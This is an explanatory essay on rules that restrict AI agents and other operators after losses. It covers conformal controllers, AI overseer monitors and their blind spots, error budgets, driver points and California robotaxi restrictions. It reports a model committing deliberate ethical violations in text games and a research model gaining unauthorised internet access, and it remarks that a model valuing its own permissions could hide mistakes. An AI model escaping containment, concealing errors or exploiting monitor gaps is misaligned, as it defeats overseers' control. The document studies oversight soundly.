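Sootla and colleagues put the remaining safety budget into the state itself. The learner starts an episode with a budget of d, and every safety cost reduces it. Leaving out the discounting of future costs, as they did in their experiments, the update is

z(t+1) = z(t) − cost(t), with z(0) = d

where z is what remains. If z falls below zero, the learner gets a large penalty at every step until the episode ends. It can therefore learn to behave differently when little budget is left, much as an investor with a thin cushion takes smaller positions. With an infinite penalty, and provided that some policy can stay within the budget, the best policy never exceeds it in any run. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate.

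In a task that involved swinging a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms with this change stayed within the budget in every test run, while versions that used a multiplier did not. In a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the learner on the double pendulum became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. This is evidence that the right amount of caution depends on the losses so far, which is the basic claim behind a contraction rule.

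How cautious the agent should be depends on how much work remains as well as on its losses. A refund agent trained in this way, with $1,500 of its monthly allowance for losses left on the last afternoon of the month, gains nothing by saving it and could do best by approving claims that it would have passed to an employee a week earlier. A retailer that sees the allowance as a limit and would rather not use it has to count losses as a cost in the task as well.

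Another drawback for an operator is that the method doesn't prevent violations while the system is still learning, so the agent should preferably learn in a simulator. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the idea of a remaining budget to language models without changing their weights. A separately trained critic model judges partial answers and guides the output.

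### The conformal controller

An operator that has bought an agent from a developer usually can't retrain it, and may not know how likely it is to fail. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, offer a rule that needs neither retraining nor probabilities. The operator chooses a dial, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it goes up. After each action the operator records a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the dial:

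new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss that the operator will tolerate and η determines how fast the dial moves. Lekeufack and colleagues reverse the dial's scale, so that higher values mean more aggressive behaviour, but the rule is the same. A rule of this kind is called a conformal controller, after conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give guarantees about error rates while assuming very little about the data.

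Suppose the retailer sets the daily limit at 5,000 × (1 − λ) dollars, with λ starting at 0, η at 0.1 and α at 1%. A wrong refund counts as a loss of 1 and any other claim as 0. One wrong refund raises λ by 0.099 and cuts the limit by $495. Each clean claim lowers λ by 0.001 and restores $5. It therefore takes 99 clean claims to reverse the cut from one wrong refund, whatever the value of η.

The controller keeps the average loss close to α, under two conditions. The loss has to be bounded, here between 0 and 1. The system also has to be "eventually safe", meaning that above some setting λ_safe the loss is no more than α. The proof is short:

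1. Add up all the updates over T actions. The final λ equals the starting λ plus η × (total loss − αT).
2. Rearrange this. The average loss is α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT).
3. λ can never rise above λ_safe + η. Below λ_safe, one update adds at most η, because the loss is at most 1. At or above λ_safe, the loss is no more than α and λ stops rising.
4. So the average loss is at most α + ((λ_safe − starting λ) / η + 1) / T.

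The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof doesn't depend on what kind of claims arrive or in what order, so the bound holds even if fraudsters choose them. This guarantee is stronger than any of the bandit results, most of which assume that each option's average reward stays the same. If the system needs K steps to become safe after the dial goes up, as a moving robot might, K replaces the 1 in the bound.

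The retailer's limit reaches zero when λ is 1, so λ_safe is 1 and the last term is 11 / T. The average loss could still be as high as 12% after 100 claims and 2%, twice the target, after 1,100 claims. A higher η would shorten this early period but make the limit fluctuate more.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to cross a busy square while keeping an average distance of two metres from the nearest pedestrian, and λ set how strongly it avoided people. A planner that ignored pedestrians crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. A planner fixed at the most cautious setting never got across. The controller crossed in about 16 to 17 seconds without a collision when η was high enough, but at the lowest η tested it reacted too slowly and hit someone. Even in the runs without a collision, the robot came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres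 of a person, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average distance.

The two conditions are harder to meet than they look. Bounding the loss means choosing a maximum. If the retailer counts its largest possible refund as 1, a leak of the whole customer database also counts as 1. Eventual safety requires a fallback that does little harm itself, and not every job has one.

The controller can also make an operator too relaxed about a good agent. In the retailer's case, if λ has no lower limit, 10,000 clean claims lower it by 10, and it then takes about 100 wrong refunds to bring it back to where it started. The simple remedy is never to let λ fall below zero. This doesn't weaken the upper bound on the average loss, because it can only make the system more cautious than under the original rule.

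### A language model under a conformal controller

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used a conformal controller on AI agents. At each step, the agent rates how useful each possible action would be. Several weaker AI models, the overseers, also score every action, and the system adds up how far their scores differ from the scores they give to a safe baseline action. It then picks the action with the highest value of

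usefulness − λ × difference from the baseline

and updates λ after seeing the loss. When λ is high enough, no action is useful enough to outweigh the penalty and the agent always takes the baseline action. This makes the system eventually safe, as long as the baseline does no harm and the overseers can tell other actions apart from it. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it.

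Their main test for this purpose used text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was the player, and five copies of a smaller model were the overseers, each watching for a different kind of wrongdoing. The baseline action was whichever one involved the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations that the player could have avoided. In one of the two games, over ten runs of 100 steps, Overman and Bayati got these results:

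| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates follow the targets fairly well. The rate at the 5% target is a little high, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. This is plausible because λ peaked at 0.82 on average at this target, and with η at 0.1 the second step of the proof would allow an excess of about eight percentage points after 100 steps.

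With a 15% target, the agent committed about two-fifths fewer violations than the unconstrained agent and earned as much reward. With a 5% target, its reward was only slightly above that of always taking the baseline action, and rewards varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supplied the violation counts, so the test doesn't show how the controller handles harm that the model can't recognise. Overman and Bayati's other test, on code editing, also gave rates close to the targets, though they say that it can't replace measurements from real deployments.

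They also worked out what happens when the operator sees losses late or inaccurately. If a loss can take up to D steps to appear, the bound becomes

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − starting λ) / η + D + 1) / T

(they count steps from zero, so T here is their t + 1). If audits uncover wrong refunds up to 500 claims later, the bound after 1,000 claims is 50 percentage points higher than without the delay. The effect fades in the long run, but an operator can't wait for that when the damage happens within a single trading day, as it did with Mohammadi's purchasing agents.

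For noisy observations, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ and has an extra term:

σ × √(2 × log(1/δ) / T)

where σ measures the size of the errors. This term also vanishes with time, but only if the errors cancel out on average. The retailer's errors don't, because overpaid customers rarely complain. If it notices only half of the wrong refunds, the controller will hold the rate it sees at about 1% while the true rate can be about 2%, and no amount of data will correct this.

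Overman and Bayati acknowledge the method's limits. In many real settings, operators learn the true loss only occasionally, or have to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Choosing a baseline with no loss can be difficult. The method also controls a long-run rate, so it suits common mistakes better than very rare disasters. For example, if an agent causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 actions, a controller with a 1% target becomes more cautious for the next 99 actions and then relaxes again.

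### Guarantees that can't wait for the average

A limit on the long-run average error rate can be the wrong guarantee even for ordinary errors. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a small medical model under a contract allowing at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of things like dosage. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would break the contract, even if the model did well over the next hundred thousand.

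Their method makes the opposite presumption and lets the system release an answer only if the model's confidence in it passes a threshold that the evidence has already shown to be safe. For each candidate threshold, the method keeps a score that starts at 1. Every answer that passes the check raises the score a little, and every failure lowers it by much more. The score of an unsafe threshold has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so the operator can trust a threshold once its score gets that high. Until then, the model gives no answers at that level of confidence.

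With high probability, the failure rate among released answers then never exceeds the target plus a margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers released, so it is widest at the start, when the hospital most needs protection. The evidence also takes time to build up, and the waiting time grows with the inverse square of the distance between a threshold's failure rate and the target. With a 5% target, a threshold at which 4% of answers fail therefore needs roughly four times as much evidence as one at which 3% fail. Khosravi and Huo proved that no test can improve on this rate. In their experiments, their method was the only one of ten that kept to its guarantee in every setting without refusing to answer altogether.

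They also insist on counting failures as a share of released answers. The conformal controller is weak here because it averages over all steps, including those on which the system took the baseline action. If the target is 5% and the agent acts on its own only half the time, up to 10% of its own actions can be harmful. Harmless baseline steps can also relax the controller. After a series of wrong refunds, the retailer's employees would raise the agent's limit by $5 with each claim they handled correctly, just as their work builds up the slack in a conservative bandit. The guarantee holds for the retailer's refunds as a whole but doesn't measure the agent's reliability.

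The question of what to divide by also applies to phone agents. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets a user choose a harm budget for an agent that taps and types on a phone. A separate model estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the agent may carry out only those below a threshold. The rest go to another model, which can prompt the user for confirmation, send the action back to the agent for reconsideration or stop the agent. *CORA* describes a 1% budget as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but its formula counts harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent carries out only a fifth of the actions it proposes, as many as 5% of those it carries out could be harmful.

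Their threshold is set from labelled examples collected before deployment and then stays fixed. With 999 examples and a 1% budget, it is the highest threshold that would have let through at most nine harmful actions. The user doesn't have to suffer losses before the agent becomes careful, but the method works only if the examples resemble what the agent will meet. When conditions change, such as when people start to use different apps, Feng and colleagues can give more weight to the examples most like the new conditions. If the risk model becomes less accurate, an incident will not tighten the threshold, and the agent will keep the same autonomy until someone recalibrates it.

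## The case for a formula from incentives: agreeing in advance to cut back after losses

The formulas from finance and machine learning limit the damage an agent can do, but they aren't meant to make anyone more careful. Economists have a separate argument for cutting back after losses, because people will work harder to prevent a loss if they expect it to reduce their future business. The argument holds even if nobody can tell whether a particular loss was anyone's fault.

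### A contract for rare, large losses

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies an owner who hires a manager to run a profitable but dangerous business, such as a refinery or a bank. (Economists call them the principal and the agent, but "manager" avoids confusion with AI agents.) Large losses are rare and come at random. The manager can make them less likely by taking care, but can't rule them out. The owner sees every loss but can't see how much care the manager takes. The manager has no money to pay for the damage, so the owner can only take away the manager's future earnings.

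Suppose the retailer pays a small start-up, the developer, to run the refund agent. At the full limit of $5,000 a day, the developer spends $20 a day on staff to check a sample of claims. A fraud ring gets past the agent on average once every 1,000 days with these checks, and three times every 1,000 days without them. A ring that takes the full limit every day for a week costs the retailer $35,000. The developer is therefore spending $20 a day to prevent an expected $70 a day in losses that would fall on the retailer.

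The best contract keeps track of two quantities. One is the size of the project, X, which here is the daily limit. The other is the manager's promised value, W, which is what the developer can expect to earn from the rest of the contract. The contract follows from four steps:

1. Skipping the checks saves the developer $20 a day and raises the daily chance of a loss by 0.002.
2. Skipping them doesn't pay if each loss lowers W by at least 20 / 0.002, or $10,000. In general the drop must be at least bX, where b is the gain from carelessness per unit of size, divided by the increase in the loss rate.
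3. W can't go below zero, because the developer can't pay. So W must be at least $10,000 before any loss, or the threat is empty.
4. The same has to be true just after a loss, so that the developer still has enough to lose from the next one. If W is now too low, the retailer has to make carelessness less tempting, and it does so by shrinking the project.

If W starts at $35,000 and three losses come close together, the contract runs like this:

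| | Promised value | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| After the first loss | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| After the second | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| After the third | $5,000 | $2,500 |

After the third loss, the developer has only half the stake that the full limit requires, so the limit halves. Whenever W is below 2bX just before a loss, the new size is the remaining promised value divided by b. This is again the cushion rule from finance, with the developer's stake in place of the investor's cushion, but it takes effect later. The first two losses cost the developer money but don't change the limit, because a smaller project earns less and the owner shrinks it only as a last resort.

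The $10,000 drop depends only on how much the developer saves by cutting corners and how much its care reduces the risk, not on the $35,000 of damage. The retailer's own contraction rule does count every dollar of loss. That is right for a rule meant to limit damage, but a rule meant to encourage care should be harshest where carelessness is most tempting and hardest to detect. The model assumes that all losses are equally bad for a given project size, so it doesn't show how to weigh a small incident against a large one.

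The case for shrinking the project depends on the assumption that care costs more when the project is larger. That is reasonable when care means having staff check a share of the claims. It is much less reasonable for work on the AI model itself, such as testing it against new kinds of fraud, which may cost the same whether the limit is $5,000 or $500. In that case, halving the limit would not make the developer less tempted to skip the work, and if the developer had too little left to lose, the retailer would have to end the contract.

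### Growth after a clean record

The promised value recovers between losses. If the developer discounts future income at 10% a year, it would have to go nearly two years without a loss after the third fraud before the retailer could leave the limit unchanged after a fourth.

Growth usually has to wait longer than that. The manager gains more from carelessness in a bigger project, so the owner lets the project grow only once the manager has enough at stake relative to its size, which takes a long record without losses. The owner starts paying the manager only when that relative stake is higher still, and then pays a steady wage until the next loss. Growth comes before pay because both sides gain from a larger project.

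If expansion is cheap enough, however, the owner should always let the project grow as fast as is practical and rely on cuts after losses. This may suit AI agents better than the main case, since raising a limit in software costs almost nothing. If so, the model gives less support than it first seems to for a long probation before any autonomy returns.

Even a careful manager has losses, so the project could still shrink away over the years. For the case of cheap expansion, Biais and colleagues proved two results about the long run. If the fastest possible growth rate, γ, is close to zero, the project's size tends to zero with certainty. It grows without bound if

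γ > λ² / (ρ − γ + λ)

where λ is the loss rate with care and ρ is the manager's discount rate. With one loss every 20 years and a discount rate of 10%, growth of about 2% a year is enough. The theorem leaves a gap between the two conditions. For the retailer, the first result is a warning: if its restoration rule hardly lets the limit rise, the limit will drift towards zero even if the developer never skips a check.

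### Who feels the cut

The incentive works only on someone who can reduce the risk and loses something when autonomy shrinks. A developer that earns a fee on each refund meets both conditions, but one that charges a flat subscription loses nothing until the retailer cancels.

A developer with a thousand customers is harder to influence, because skimping on testing saves it money across its whole business, while a lower limit at one retailer barely affects its income. Many customers would need similar rules, or an insurer could act for all of them. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) describes an insurance version of the contract. The firm keeps a cash reserve and pays a fixed part of each loss from it, while the insurer pays the rest. If the reserve can't cover the firm's share of another loss, the firm has to shrink. In the refund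 example, the developer would pay $10,000 of each fraud and the insurer $25,000.

A retailer that builds and runs its own agent is both owner and manager, so it already has a strong incentive to prevent fraud. A rule could still help where one department benefits from fast refunds and another is responsible for the losses, or where customers suffer the harm.

The AI model itself would respond to the incentive only if it knew the rule and roughly how much budget was left, favoured actions that preserve its autonomy in later tasks, and could take more care than it already does. The cut would also have to affect the system that made the choice, or one whose future that system takes into account, but a developer may replace the model before the limit recovers.

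Deploying a model doesn't by itself create these conditions. If nothing in the model's instructions or memory mentions the limit, lowering it can't make the model more careful. Training can make a system respond to a budget, as it did for Sootla and colleagues' learners. But an operator may not want a model that values its own permissions, since such a model would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Even if the model doesn't respond to the limit, a contraction rule can still reduce losses and motivate the people who build and run the agent.

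### Why the rule has to bind

Under the best contract, the manager always takes care, so every loss is bad luck, and both sides know it. Shrinking a profitable project after a loss costs them both money, so they would rather abandon the contract and leave the project at its current size. But if the manager expects this, the threat of shrinking no longer works, and he gains by skipping the checks. Biais and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both sides can fully commit in advance.

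This is the strongest reason to prefer a formula to a decision after each incident. After the third fraud, the retailer has customers waiting and the developer can plausibly blame an unusually clever gang. Restoring the limit may well be sensible that day, but a developer that can count on such decisions has less reason to keep checking claims. The argument assumes that even an investigation can't reliably show whether the developer did its checks. If it could, the retailer could penalise skipped checks without penalising bad luck.

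Google uses an agreement of this kind between its own teams. Product developers want to release new features, while reliability engineers want services to stay up, and changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. If the service exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends error budgets because a shared number removes an ongoing source of tension between the two groups.

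If the team's own bug used up the budget, the team must work on reliability. It may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network fault, a load test or an outage at another team that has frozen its own releases. As written, the policy still freezes the team's releases in these cases. Disputes about the calculation or the required response go to the chief technology officer. The policy says it isn't meant as a punishment, although one of its stated goals is to provide an incentive to balance reliability with new features.

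Google's commitment is weaker after very large losses. If one outage uses up a month's budget in a day, the rule implies a month without releases. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this may be unacceptable and suggests releasing much more slowly instead. In another policy it describes, the reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. These are reasonable ways to run a service, but they weaken the rule when the pressure to make an exception is greatest.

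The same idea is now spreading to AI agents, though not every version commits the operator to cutting back. Telukunta and colleagues would move an agent towards human review as its error budget runs down. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, lists four responses to an exhausted budget: sending an alert, freezing new deployments, slowing the agent down or cutting it off. The default is to send an alert, so an operator that keeps the default hasn't committed to cutting anything. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says that Google runs a risk check on every action an AI agent proposes in live systems, and that the state of the error budget is one input to that check. Past failures can therefore count against an agent's next action even if the agent didn't cause them.

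### Evidence from penalty points

Many countries have tried applying a contraction rule to drivers. Each traffic offence adds penalty points to a driver's record, or deducts them from an initial balance, and a driver who reaches the limit loses their licence.

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, combined 26 studies from 11 countries. Accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15–20% after countries introduced a points system, and offences and risky behaviour fell by about 30%. The effects lasted about 16 months on average. Most of the longer-lasting effects were in Spain and Italy, where large publicity campaigns accompanied the new systems. In the Emirati city of Al Ain, where traffic monitoring was poor, points had no significant effect on speeding.

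The true effects may be smaller. The funnel plots, which compare the results of more and less precise studies, suggest that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. The published figures also imply that Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño averaged the logarithms of the percentage reductions, a method that cannot include studies that found no reduction. A newer review by Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, estimates falls of about 10% in deaths and about 9% in non-fatal injuries.

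These comparisons can't separate the threat of losing a licence from other changes at the same time, such as those in policing and publicity. Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues got closer in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011) by following individual drivers in Quebec through the records of 41,290 licences. Points there expired after two years, and drivers lost their licence at 12 points, or at 15 from 1990.

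Bad drivers collect more points, so if the threat had no effect, drivers with more points should always be more likely to offend again. This was true up to seven points, and a driver with seven was 2.65 times as likely to commit an offence as a similar driver with none. Beyond seven the pattern reversed, and a driver who went from seven points to nine became 19% less likely to offend. The effect of the threat itself was probably larger than 19%, because the extra points would normally indicate a worse driver.

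This was at least seven years after Quebec introduced the system in 1978, so the threat can keep influencing people close to the limit long after its initial effect has faded. But only about 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points. The evidence on accidents was weaker, since accident risk kept rising up to ten points. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that some drivers may simply have watched more closely for radar. They also couldn't separate accidents that were the driver's fault from the rest in their data.

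In December 1992, Quebec also began charging higher insurance premiums to drivers with more points, and offences fell by 15%. There was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

The premiums rose in steps, so the incentive was uneven. Just before a premium was due, another offence would add an average of about $48 to the bill of a driver with two points, but only about $3 for a driver with four. The driver with four points had already moved into the next price band, and one more offence was unlikely to push them into a higher one. Similarly, a developer whose agent has just dropped an autonomy level may have little to lose from its next few errors, a problem that a smooth formula avoids.

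### Losses that nobody sees

The most serious objection is that the theory assumes the owner sees every loss, though not how much care the developer takes. If the retailer discovers only a fraction q of the losses, each discovered loss has to cost the developer 1/q times as much to have the same effect. At a discovery rate of one half, the $10,000 drop becomes $20,000. The developer also gains by concealing losses, and it gains more when the penalty is harsher.

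The usual reply is that large losses tend to come to light without the manager's help. A refinery manager can't hide an explosion, and the loss of $35,000 to a fraud ring in a week will show up in the retailer's accounts. Customers can also report harm. Google's Detectr system, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, groups complaints from support tickets, social media and forums to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses. A similar system could find customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused.

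The reply is weaker for small overpayments, which rarely produce complaints. The retailer could audit a random sample of claims and charge the developer more for each error it finds, but only up to the developer's stake. If audits caught one careless loss in ten, each one caught would have to cost the developer $100,000 at the full daily limit. The developer has only $35,000 of promised value to lose, so it would have enough reason to take care only if the daily limit were $1,750 or less.

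## The case for judgement: deciding restrictions one incident at a time

An investigation can often show whether a software developer was careful, but the incentive argument for a binding formula assumes that it can't. The refund agent leaves a log, and an engineer can run a disputed claim through the agent again to see what went wrong. People who favour judgement want the operator to investigate this way before deciding whether to restrict the agent.

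Suppose the agent pays out $1,000 in wrong refunds in a week. Under the retailer's formula, the daily limit falls to $2,500 whatever the reason. If the courier's tracking feed failed for a morning and listed delivered parcels as lost, the cut is pointless, because the feed is working again. If a customer has found a message that makes the agent approve any claim, the cut is much too small, since other people will soon copy the message. If the developer has released a new version of the model that misreads dates, the retailer should go back to the old version and leave the limit alone. The retailer could write an exception into the formula for every cause it can think of, but the next incident may have a cause that isn't on the list.

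California has used judgement to restrict driverless cars since 2021. A robotaxi is very different from an agent that pays refunds, but its operator also holds permissions that someone else can shrink. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants them, and enough of its decisions are public to compare with what a formula would have done.

### Pony.ai and Cruise

Under rules from 2018, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes how the DMV used this power against two companies.

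In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to rounding errors. A harmless difference between two numbers could make a diagnostic check wrongly report that the car wasn't where it was supposed to be. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and the federal regulator accepted the repair for all three affected cars. The DMV restored the permit only in late 2022, and then required a safety driver in the car. It had also suspended the company again over safety violations involving its test drivers, which may explain part of the delay.

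Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got permission from another state agency in August 2023 to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV was reluctant to shut the whole service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it.

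### More ways to restrict a fleet

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it order restrictions like those for which it had needed Cruise's consent. It can now reduce the number of cars, restrict the hours, areas, types of road and weather in which they may drive, and require a person in the car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed limits. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem that led to it.

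California's rules don't say how many incidents lead to a restriction, so the state uses judgement to remove autonomy. The rules do set a number for granting it, since a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing it without one. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme does nearly the reverse, demoting an agent automatically and requiring a committee to approve its return.

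California also treats robotaxis differently from human drivers, who lose their licences after a certain number of violations under a points system. Since 2026, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, but the notice carries no set penalty. A good reason not to copy the points system directly is that thousands of Waymo cars run on shared software, so a limit meant for one person could quickly disqualify the whole fleet. Any such limit would have to account for miles driven.

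The California DMV has also learned that a count can measure the wrong thing. For years, companies testing driverless cars had to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the self-driving mode switched off or a test driver took over. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. They included routine and precautionary interventions, so a formula based on them would have penalised companies whose test drivers were careful. Under the new rules, companies report system failures, cars stranded in traffic and miles travelled, among other things.

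### Waymo's freeway ban

On 18 May 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into active construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed a restriction, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp closure signs. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) covered the end of the pause on 29 July, by which time Waymo had made changes meant to prevent a repeat.

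They didn't work well enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

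On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. Its main reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that the cars kept entering zones where construction crews were present, despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

Waymo went further than the order required and paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its city service of more than half a million rides a week.

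On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns traffic directed by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The DMV has given no timetable for lifting the restriction, and there was no report by early December that it had done so.

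The DMV's response is a good example of fitting a restriction to its cause, because it banned the cars only from the roads where they were making a particular mistake. A narrower ban, covering only freeway lanes under construction, would have been useless because the cars were failing to recognise and avoid those lanes.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has made similar decisions about its own systems in training rather than deployment. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

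The changes that followed are specific to that incident. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A formula based on accumulated losses might not have triggered any restrictions, because the escape could matter a great deal without causing measurable harm.

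The DMV imposed its restriction on Waymo and will decide when to lift it, whereas OpenAI chose both when to stop and when to restart. The pauses show that a company will sometimes accept the drawbacks of stopping even when no formula requires it, but outsiders can't tell from them how many comparable incidents led to no pause.

### The Californian cases under a formula

Imagine that California had used one of two simple rules. A loss rule works like the retailer's formula. A count rule restricts a company after three incidents of the same kind in 30 days, even if nobody gets hurt. They would probably have worked out like this:

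| Case | The DMV's decision | Loss rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, October 2021 | Permit removed | Small cut | No cut |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Fleet halved by agreement | Some cut, mostly for the fire engine | Cut within days, if someone kept count |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Permit removed | Cut to the lowest level, once the dragging was known | No further cut |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Freeways closed | No cut | Freeways closed in about mid-October |

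Both rules would have restricted Pony.ai less severely than the DMV did. That would have turned out fine only because the company repaired the code at once. Neither rule distinguishes a fixed fault from one that could cause another crash. Still, the case is awkward for supporters of judgement. If the cause should decide the restriction, a company that had found and fixed a rounding error shouldn't have needed about a year to get its permit back.

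A rule based on incident counts would have lacked reliable data in August 2023. The DMV knew about stranded cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport officials had compiled emergency calls about driverless cars that January, but they believed the reported cases were a small part of the total. Under the 2026 rules, companies must report these events, so a formula would be more practical now.

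The October collision is the best Californian argument for judgement. Someone had to separate the initial impact, which a human driver caused, from the dragging that followed. If the regulator had relied on a video that ended before the dragging, it might have recorded the crash as another driver's fault, and a formula would then have left Cruise's permissions unchanged. The alleged deception also made every other report from Cruise less trustworthy. A formula could include a penalty for misleading the regulator, but someone would still have to decide whether Cruise had done so.

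The Waymo case, by contrast, supports an automatic rule based on the number of incidents. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a rule based on losses would have missed the pattern. If the eight or more incidents were spread evenly between 1 October and 6 November, a rule triggered by the third would have taken effect around the middle of October, roughly four weeks before the DMV acted. During those weeks, Waymo's cars kept driving into places where people were working.

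But the count rule works here only because someone picked the right thing to count. Waymo was giving about half a million rides a week, so eight incidents in just over five weeks is roughly one in 330,000 rides. A rule based on incidents per ride would hardly have restricted the cars, and Waymo's overall crash record, which the company says is much better than that of human drivers, would have looked reassuring too. The relevant figure is how often a car enters a closed lane it encounters. The importance of that figure would have been hard to predict, although a regulator could have tracked freeway incidents separately.

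Malik's rule for Microsoft's network agents already lowers autonomy for one category of fault at a time, which weakens the claim that only judgement can fit a restriction to its cause. A similar rule for robotaxis could have closed the freeways to them and left the city streets open. Operators need judgement when an incident fits none of the rule's categories, or when they can't trust the report.

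### Pressure and premature repairs

The DMV's decisions were hard to predict. Pony.ai lost its permit over one crash into a divider and a sign, while Cruise kept half its fleet after a series of incidents that included a collision with a fire engine. The DMV may have had sound reasons for the difference, but closing Cruise's commercial service would also have been far more disruptive than stopping Pony.ai's tests. If disruption was the reason, a company could protect itself from restrictions by growing until stopping it would be too disruptive.

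The voluntary cut also gave Cruise some control over its own restriction, because the DMV could reduce the fleet only as far as Cruise would agree to, unless it took away the permit. The April 2026 rules fix this by letting the regulator impose a partial cut without consent. They still don't provide the advance commitment that Biais and colleagues' argument requires, because a company can't work out from them how much it will be restricted after a third or a tenth construction-zone incident.

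Another difficulty with judging incidents by their cause is that the diagnosis may be wrong or the repair may fail. Waymo returned to freeways in July after making changes, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. It updated its software on 6 November, and Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. That may be the Burlingame incident with a different date, but if it was a separate one, the update didn't solve the problem either.

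The same may be true of school buses. According to Claims Journal, federal investigators are examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

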